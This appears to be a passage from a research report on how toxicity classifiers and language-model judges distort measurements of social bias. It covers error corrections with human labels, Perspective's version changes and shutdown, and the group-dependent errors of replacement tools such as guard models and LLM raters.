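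Egami and colleagues tested this on 500 texts, using a language model to estimate what share was toxic. The model's estimate was off by 34.8 points. Correcting this estimate with 100 human labels removed the bias, but the corrected estimate still had a typical error of 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 human labels alone. The language model was right about only 57% of the texts, so including it barely improved on the human labels.

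TeBlunthuis and colleagues instead build a statistical model of how the classifier's label depends on both the true label and the group. For each text without a human label, they weight the two possibilities, toxic and non-toxic, by how likely each is. In their simulations of a classifier whose errors varied with another characteristic of the text, this was the only one of three correction methods that converged on the right answer. The researcher must model the errors correctly, however. Leaving the group out of the model would amount to using pooled error rates.

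### How many labels it takes

The next table shows how precisely a researcher could estimate the gap in the running example with 1,000 human labels per group. The margins are for 95% confidence, assuming the human labels are perfect.

| Method | Margin of error on the gap |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±0.7 points |
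| Labelling every flagged text, plus a random sample of the rest | ±0.5 points |

All four methods would usually show that the gap of 1.49 points is false. Using the classifier in the plain way gives a less precise answer than ignoring it, because the number of mistakes is harder to estimate from a sample than the number of toxic texts. For every 1,000 texts about Muslims, the classifier makes about 22 mistakes, while only 10 texts are toxic.

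*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much weight the classifier's labels get. If those labels don't help, the method uses only the human labels.

Choosing which texts to label saves more labeling. The classifier flags only 278 texts about Muslims, so people can read all of them and remove every false positive. They can then label a random sample of 722 unflagged texts to estimate how many toxic ones the classifier missed. That sample would contain only one or two toxic texts, so the margin in the last row is rough.

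Yue and Vance's own method, Threadsafe, develops this idea. People label a small pilot sample, and a statistical model learns from it to predict which other texts are toxic. People then label more texts in four rounds, and the model learns from each round. A text is more likely to be selected for labeling if it has more influence on the result or if the model is less sure about it. If two texts have equal influence, one with a 50% predicted chance of being toxic is selected about five times as often as one with a 1% chance. Because the chances of selection are known, the final estimate of a difference like this one is unbiased, even if somebody designed the classifier to mislead.

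In simulations, Threadsafe's margins of error were about three-quarters as wide as those of design-based supervised learning. About 1,000 labels were enough to reject the rise in toxicity with reply depth that Claude Haiku's ratings showed, but 250 were not. Even 8,000 labels were too few to distinguish the slight fall in the human labels from no change. Similarly, a bias study can expose a large false gap between groups with relatively few labels, but may need many more to establish a small real one.

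Labelling texts by hand is still a small task relative to the size of these studies. If three people each judge 2,000 texts at ten seconds per text, the work takes about 17 hours in total. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend labelling some texts by hand before using a classifier, since the human labels may be enough to answer the question. If they aren't, the researcher can reuse them to correct for the classifier's errors.

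With human labels, a researcher can also ask the panel a better question, whether each text demeans the group it describes, and use the toxicity classifier only to help predict the answers. The corrected estimate would then measure demeaning text, including polite text. The classifier is a weak predictor of polite hostility, so using it wouldn't greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but it wouldn't bias the estimate either.

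### When the human labels are wrong

All of these corrections move the estimate towards the human raters' judgments, so if the raters are biased, the corrected result is too. Suppose 1% of the texts about each group are toxic, and the raters' only mistake is to call 1% of the non-toxic texts about Muslims toxic. The human labels then give rates of 1.99% for Muslims and 1% for Christians, and every method in the table will converge on a ratio of about 2 instead of 1. Collecting more labels from the same raters only narrows the margin of error around the wrong ratio. TeBlunthuis and colleagues and Egami and colleagues both acknowledge that their methods rely on accurate human labels.

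Human raters also produce false positives, and these outnumber true positives when toxic text is rare. On Yue and Vance's news comments, a single rater called about 6% of comments toxic when the majority of the other raters did not, even among comments that never said "you". At a base rate of 1%, such a rater would produce about six false positives for every toxic text. A language model's continuations may be easier to judge than angry news comments, but a researcher who relies on one rater per text still risks many false positives.

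Using several raters helps if their mistakes are independent. If each rater has an FPR of 6%, a majority of three would wrongly call about 1% of non-toxic texts toxic, and a majority of five about 0.2%. The number of raters can change the finding as well as its precision. With all the available raters, Yue and Vance found that a reply was 2.39 times as likely to be toxic if it answered a toxic comment. With one rater per comment, it was 1.63 times as likely.

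A majority vote doesn't remove biases that the raters share, but a researcher can look for them by calculating the gap separately for each group of raters. If Muslim and non-Muslim raters produce different gaps, the correction will reproduce the gap from whichever labels she uses, and she has to justify her choice on other grounds.

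## When the classifier changes, closes or is replaced by a language model

All of these calculations assume that the classifier stays the same, so a researcher can measure its error rates once and reuse them. But Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without telling users, so the same text could get different scores in different years.

### The same texts, scored twice

Pozzobon and colleagues measured these changes by sending old texts back to Perspective. Gehman and colleagues had scored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts by September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same prompts in February 2023, the number that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. (The paper calls this a 49% drop, but its counts give 46%.)

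The highest scores fell the most. Gehman and colleagues had selected about 25,000 full sentences from each quarter of the scale. In 2023, only 5,228 sentences still scored 0.75 or more, while 48,600 scored below 0.25.

Prompts that changed from toxic to non-toxic often contained the words "black", "white" or "sex". Some of the largest falls in score were for prompts with names and places from outside America. Another 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic, and the largest rises were mostly for prompts with slurs. The newer version was probably better, because it seems to have scored identity terms lower and real abuse higher.

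But an improvement like this also changes comparisons between groups. In the earlier example, a higher false-positive rate for texts about Muslims produced a ratio of 2.1 when there was no real difference. If Jigsaw retrained the classifier and that rate fell to the rate for texts about Christians, the ratio would become 1. Someone who tested an old language model before the update and a new one after it would conclude that the new model was less biased, even if both had written the same texts.

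The HELM benchmark ran into a similar problem within about six months of its launch, because it kept adding models without rescoring the old ones. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved continuations of all 37 models. The toxic fraction changed for 13 of them, which caused 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% and rose from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic. Its text-davinci-003 stayed at 10.1% but dropped three places because other models' toxic fractions fell below its own. Many models had such similar scores that a small change could move them many places in the ranking.

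Mixing old and new scores can also mislead. Researchers often used the published 2020 scores to decide which prompts were toxic, then scored their models' continuations with the current version of Perspective. Many of those "toxic" prompts were harmless by the newer standard, and harmless prompts tend to get milder continuations. Models therefore looked less toxic than they did when Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the prompts.

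Papers on detoxification compared fresh results for a new method with results copied from earlier papers for older ones. A new method could therefore appear to beat an old one just because its output was scored later. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored one method's continuations a few months after publication, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%.

Perspective didn't let users choose an earlier version, so researchers could safely compare models only by rescoring all the texts at the same time. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their continuations and the date of scoring. They also suggest that benchmarks like HELM rescore a fixed set of texts whenever they add a model, and rescore all the older models if those scores have changed.

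### One tool as filter and grader

Of the 241 papers in Hartmann and colleagues' survey, 18 are critiques. The other 223 used Perspective in four ways.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a system to test or compare with other classifiers | 83 |
| To evaluate language models | 61 |
| To study online discussion | 50 |
| To filter training data | 29 |

Hartmann and colleagues worry about cases where a developer filters a model's training data with Perspective and someone then grades the finished model with it. For example, a classifier might remove every page it flags from a collection in which 1,000 pages mention a particular group.

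| Kind of page | Before filtering | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude insults | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Polite hostility | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Harmless | 800 | 80 | 720 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 | 820 |

Of the remaining 820 pages, 100 (12%) are still hostile, but the same classifier flags none of the 820, so the data looks clean. A model trained on these pages is likely to learn the polite hostility that the classifier misses, and the classifier will then give the model's text good toxicity scores. The scores also don't reflect the loss of 80 harmless pages, which can leave a model worse at writing about the group.

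Researchers have also used Perspective's scores as labels to train other classifiers and detoxification methods, including DExperts, and then used Perspective to evaluate the results. A method that learned Perspective's mistakes would score well on such a test.

Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this loop is qualitative, so it's unclear how much the loop has distorted published results. Filtering still has some use, since it removed most of the crude insults in the example. The remedy is to have the model graded by something that makes different mistakes from the filter, preferably human raters. Detoxify is only a partial remedy because it was trained on Jigsaw's labels.

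### What an archive of scores can do

Perspective remains in service until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February and isn't helping users move to another tool. Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind. Yue and Vance used Detoxify as a stand-in for Perspective in their October 2026 study because Perspective no longer admitted new users.

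Before the shutdown, Hartmann and colleagues collected Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Their archive contains each text's identifier and scores but not the text itself, so users have to get the texts from the original datasets. Some social media posts may no longer be available.

The archive lets researchers compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts. If a dataset records which group each text is about, they can also check whether the two tools disagree more on texts about some groups than others. Researchers who want to continue an older series of measurements could use the comparison to estimate how to convert the new tool's scores to Perspective's. The conversion would be reliable only for texts similar to those in the archive.

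The archive can't be used to score new continuations, because a language model will almost never write a sentence that is already in it. It is also of little use for swapping identity terms. A researcher who finds the score for a sentence about a Muslim can't find out how Perspective would have scored the same sentence about a Christian unless the archive includes both. And because the archive is a snapshot, it doesn't preserve the earlier versions of Perspective that produced many published results.

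A new classifier trained to imitate the archived scores would also learn Perspective's errors. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only for historical comparison. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers whose scores researchers have adjusted to match human judgments.

### The replacements

Researchers have four main kinds of automatic replacement.

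| Replacement | What it returns | Main difficulty for a bias test |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | A toxicity score from 0 to 1 | It learned from Jigsaw's labels |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Scores for 13 fixed categories, including hate and harassment | OpenAI can change the model without changing its name |
| Guard models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | A judgment of whether a text breaks a written policy | The result depends on the policy |
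| General language models | Whatever rating the tester asks for | The result depends on the model, prompt and scale |

Detoxify is the closest substitute. Anyone can keep a copy, so a researcher can rerun the same version years later. But it covers only seven languages, and its documentation warns of bias "towards already vulnerable minority groups".

OpenAI's endpoint is free, as Perspective was. Researchers reach it through a name that always points to the latest version, so, as with Perspective, results from different dates may not be comparable.

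Guard models are language models trained to check text against a set of rules. A tester could in principle write a rule against demeaning a group, which is closer to social bias than rudeness is, but the rules can also cover matters that have little to do with bias. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares three guard models and finds agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard's agreement with the other two was only about half that. Among sentences that simpler filters had let through, more than two-thirds of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy. A tester who counted every "unsafe" verdict as toxicity could therefore report bias against a group when the model had only quoted more copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, in writing about it.

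*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested guard models, OpenAI's endpoint and general language models on reclaimed slurs, which members of a community use among themselves with pride or affection. At least five people from the relevant community judged each of 300 posts, and about 59% counted as reclaimed uses. Every system agreed poorly with these judgments, with scores between −0.10 and 0.30, and agreement was lowest for the slur against Black people.

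WildGuard, a guard model, flagged every reclaimed post. However, its makers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots, and Chance and Chang used its label for whether a request is harmful, although the posts weren't requests. OpenAI's endpoint often wrongly gave reclaimed posts high scores for hate and harassment, but it gave many hostile posts containing a slur against women a hate score near zero.

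Chance and Chang also changed ShieldGemma's policy to state that reclaimed language was not a violation. ShieldGemma's F1 score for recognising reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so ShieldGemma became more lenient towards real abuse.

On ordinary toxicity ratings, general language models come closer to the human average than toxicity classifiers do. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten language models rate 521 sentences written by another model. Fifteen people also rated each sentence from 1 to 7. Each model was tested with every combination of four rating scales and three prompts. The average rating from each combination of model, scale and prompt typically differed from the human average by 0.16 points. After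 conversion to the same scale, Perspective's average was 0.82 points below the human average and Detoxify's was 1.03 points below.

That comparison is a little unfair to Perspective because its score isn't meant to measure severity. Still, the language models' ratings were very close to people's.

On a scale from −3 to 3, the language models rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, and changing only the scale could shift a model's average rating by up to 0.93 points. A shift that is the same for every group cancels out when a researcher subtracts one group's mean from another's. Vaugrante and Hagendorff don't compare groups, so their results don't show whether the shift is the same for all of them.

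### Changing only the group's name

A model can rate text accurately overall but apply a different standard to each group. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models for this with sentences from HateCheck, a test set for hate speech detectors. They used 421 templates (325 hateful and 96 not), each filled in for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

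All four models did well on the usual measure, balanced accuracy, scoring between 0.953 and 0.966 on the whole of HateCheck. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of harmless sentences left unflagged.

Wang and Song then calculated how much more often each model missed hateful statements about one group than the same statements about the others. For a single template, let *e* be 1 if the model misses the statement about women and 0 if it catches it. Let *ē* be the share of the other six versions that it misses. The excess miss rate for women is the average over all hateful templates of

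*e* − *ē*.

A template contributes 1 if the model misses only the version about women, and 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83, if it also misses one other version. Difficult wording can't create an excess by itself, because all seven versions are worded the same apart from the group's name.

| Model | Excess miss rate for women | With a written definition |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 8.3 points | 6.7 points |
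| DeepSeek Flash | 4.4 points | 2.6 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |

The fourth model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, had an excess of 0.6 points, which could be chance.

The written definition came from HateCheck and listed sex among the protected characteristics, but it didn't close the gap. The decreases for Hy4 and DeepSeek were small enough to be due to chance, so the study doesn't show whether the definition helped slightly or not at all.

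The definition also raised Hy4's excess miss rate for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It covered national and ethnic origin but didn't mention immigrants, and Hy4's explanations for some of the new misses cited this omission. Anyone writing a policy for a guard model therefore needs to choose carefully which groups to name.

Wang and Song also compared the reasons the models gave. Hy4 called "I really can't stand women like you" a personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Its explanations showed a similar contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it flagged a statement about another group but not the same statement about women. This pattern is consistent with a different standard for statements about women, although a model's explanation may not reveal what caused its answer.

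The models can be partly defended, because "that woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the person's identity. A human reader could reasonably see "I really am just going to murder that woman" as a threat against an individual. This doesn't explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening."

These results also don't apply directly to the usual gender test, because HateCheck's seven groups don't include men. All four models come from Chinese companies, so other companies' models may behave differently.

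Toxic text is rare in most bias tests, so even Hy4's gap would have little effect there. If 1% of the text were toxic, the gap would lower the flagged share for women by only 0.08 percentage points. GLM's false positives are a bigger concern because it flagged harmless sentences about Black people 3.6 points more often than the same sentences about other groups. This would raise the flagged share for Black people by almost 3.6 points.

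Wang and Song attribute most of the apparent differences in false positives to reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. Reclaimed slurs can't explain the remaining 3.6-point difference, which comes from identical templates. But that estimate rests on only about five sentences, and its margin of error runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points. Researchers would need to check GLM on many more harmless texts before using it in a bias test.

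Using several language models as a panel may not help much. On HateCheck as a whole, all four models were wrong about the same 26 sentences. If their errors had been independent, all four would have been wrong about only three or so. Most of the 26 were insults to individuals, which HateCheck doesn't count as hate speech.

### The word "you"

Yue and Vance found a different fault in language models that label toxicity. The models often wrongly treated the word "you" as a sign of toxicity in news comments that human raters had judged non-toxic. Claude Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you".

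The table gives the false-positive rates for comments with different numbers of second-person words, which include "your" and "yourself".

| Labeller | No second-person words | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 12% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet | 17% | 52% |
| Detoxify | 3% | 8% |
| One human rater | 6% | 10% |

The language models' results differ from Detoxify's partly because of how many comments each flagged overall. Haiku flagged 22% of comments, while Yue and Vance set Detoxify to flag 7.6%, the same share as the human raters. When Yue and Vance set seven language models to flag about that share, each model's false-positive rate for comments with at least four such words was still 3.3 to 5.1 times its rate for comments with none. Detoxify's ratio was 3.2, so it has the same fault to some extent.

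Comments that address someone may also be ruder in ways the raters missed. To test this, Yue and Vance changed only the pronouns. In one set of clearly non-toxic replies, changing "you" to "they" lowered the share that Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%. In another set, changing "they" to "you" raised it from 9.8% to 14.6%. The pronoun itself therefore causes many of the false positives.

Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't in itself toxic increased the false rise in toxicity with reply depth. Giving it eight labelled examples also increased the false rise, though it slightly improved Haiku's agreement with people. Showing it the comment that each reply answered made the false rise worse too.

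The fault largely disappeared in conversations between people and chatbots. Haiku flagged safe messages with a second-person word no more often than safe messages without one (the difference was −0.2 points), although it flagged those with three or more such words more often than those with none. This may be because people and chatbots address each other all the time, so "you" is less likely to suggest a quarrel.

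This null result is encouraging for bias tests, because chatbot conversations are closer to a language model's output than news comments are. But a continuation about a neighbour is usually a third-person story, unlike either. Suppose 30% of the harmless continuations about Muslims contain dialogue with the word "you", compared with 10% of those about Christians. Haiku flagged non-toxic news comments 16.9 percentage points more often when they contained a second-person word. The same effect here would create a false gap of about 3.4 points between the two groups, though there would be almost no gap if Haiku behaved as it did with chatbot conversations.

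Yue and Vance didn't test continuations, so we don't know which is more likely. A researcher can check by counting how often "you" appears in the texts about each group. If the counts are similar, this fault can't change the comparison much.

### Language models judging text about different groups

Researchers already use language models as judges in bias tests, sometimes with very loose instructions. In *TriEval*, a language model compared two responses about different demographic groups and set its own threshold for how much difference counted as bias. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation research that found fewer than 8% of studies using a language model as a judge explicitly checked it against human judgment.

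In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini label about 7,800 texts that six language models had written about 34 identity groups. Its labels matched existing human labels for 86.4% of the texts, but the F1 scores varied widely between groups.

| Lowest F1 scores | Highest F1 scores |
|---|---|
| Asian people: 0.754 | Christians: 0.959 |
| Black people: 0.761 | Mormons: 0.955 |
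| Non-binary people: 0.771 | Men: 0.915 |

An F1 score also depends on how much of the text is hateful, so these differences don't prove that GPT-5-mini's error rates varied between groups. The published counts imply an overall TPR of about 92% and an FPR of about 18%. In a new collection that Becker and colleagues made in the same way, the share of texts that were hateful ranged from 38% to 53% across groups. If the overall error rates applied to every group, those shares would produce F1 scores between about 0.83 and 0.88. The reported range is much wider, so the error rates probably did differ.

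An FPR of 18% would ruin a bias test in which only 1% of the text was toxic. But the texts behind that figure were unusually hard to judge, because many were responses to requests for hateful statements and some of the older models wrote nonsense. In a sample of newer texts, GPT-5-mini's labels matched the human ones for all 200 texts by two recent OpenAI models. Those models refused most of the requests and wrote nothing hateful, so GPT-5-mini had little opportunity to make a mistake.

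Atil and colleagues also found that models' accuracy in detecting toxicity towards different groups ranged from 41% to 100%. GPT-3 wrote 40% of the texts in their test.

*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. When researchers replaced words such as "man" and "woman" with neutral ones before a language model judged the texts, the pattern of gender differences across 19 categories barely changed, with a correlation of about 0.99. This suggests that the differences came from the texts themselves, not from the judge's reaction to gendered words. However, the categories covered persuasive language, not toxicity, and a high correlation wouldn't rule out an error that shifted all of them by the same amount.

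*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no group for which a language model's ratings were consistently less accurate. This is limited evidence that the model treats groups equally, because its ratings agreed poorly with people's for most groups. Overall agreement on how aggressive the replies were was 0.04, barely better than chance.

Spelling can also affect a judge's verdict. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, had four language models judge 3,822 responses to questions that invited a stereotype, such as which of two tired workers lacked stamina. The judges decided whether each response favoured one answer or stayed neutral, then judged it again after the researchers added typos or informal spelling. The changes were far more likely to turn a neutral verdict into a biased one than the reverse, by as much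 as 120 to 1.

With typos in roughly three words out of ten, Llama 3.1 changed 10.7% of its verdicts as a judge, while GPT-5.4 changed 1.7%. Language models usually spell correctly, so typos are unlikely to matter much in a bias test. Informal spelling could matter more, because a model may use it more often when it imitates the speech of a particular group. A judge like Llama 3.1 could then report more bias in the texts about that group even if their content was no worse.
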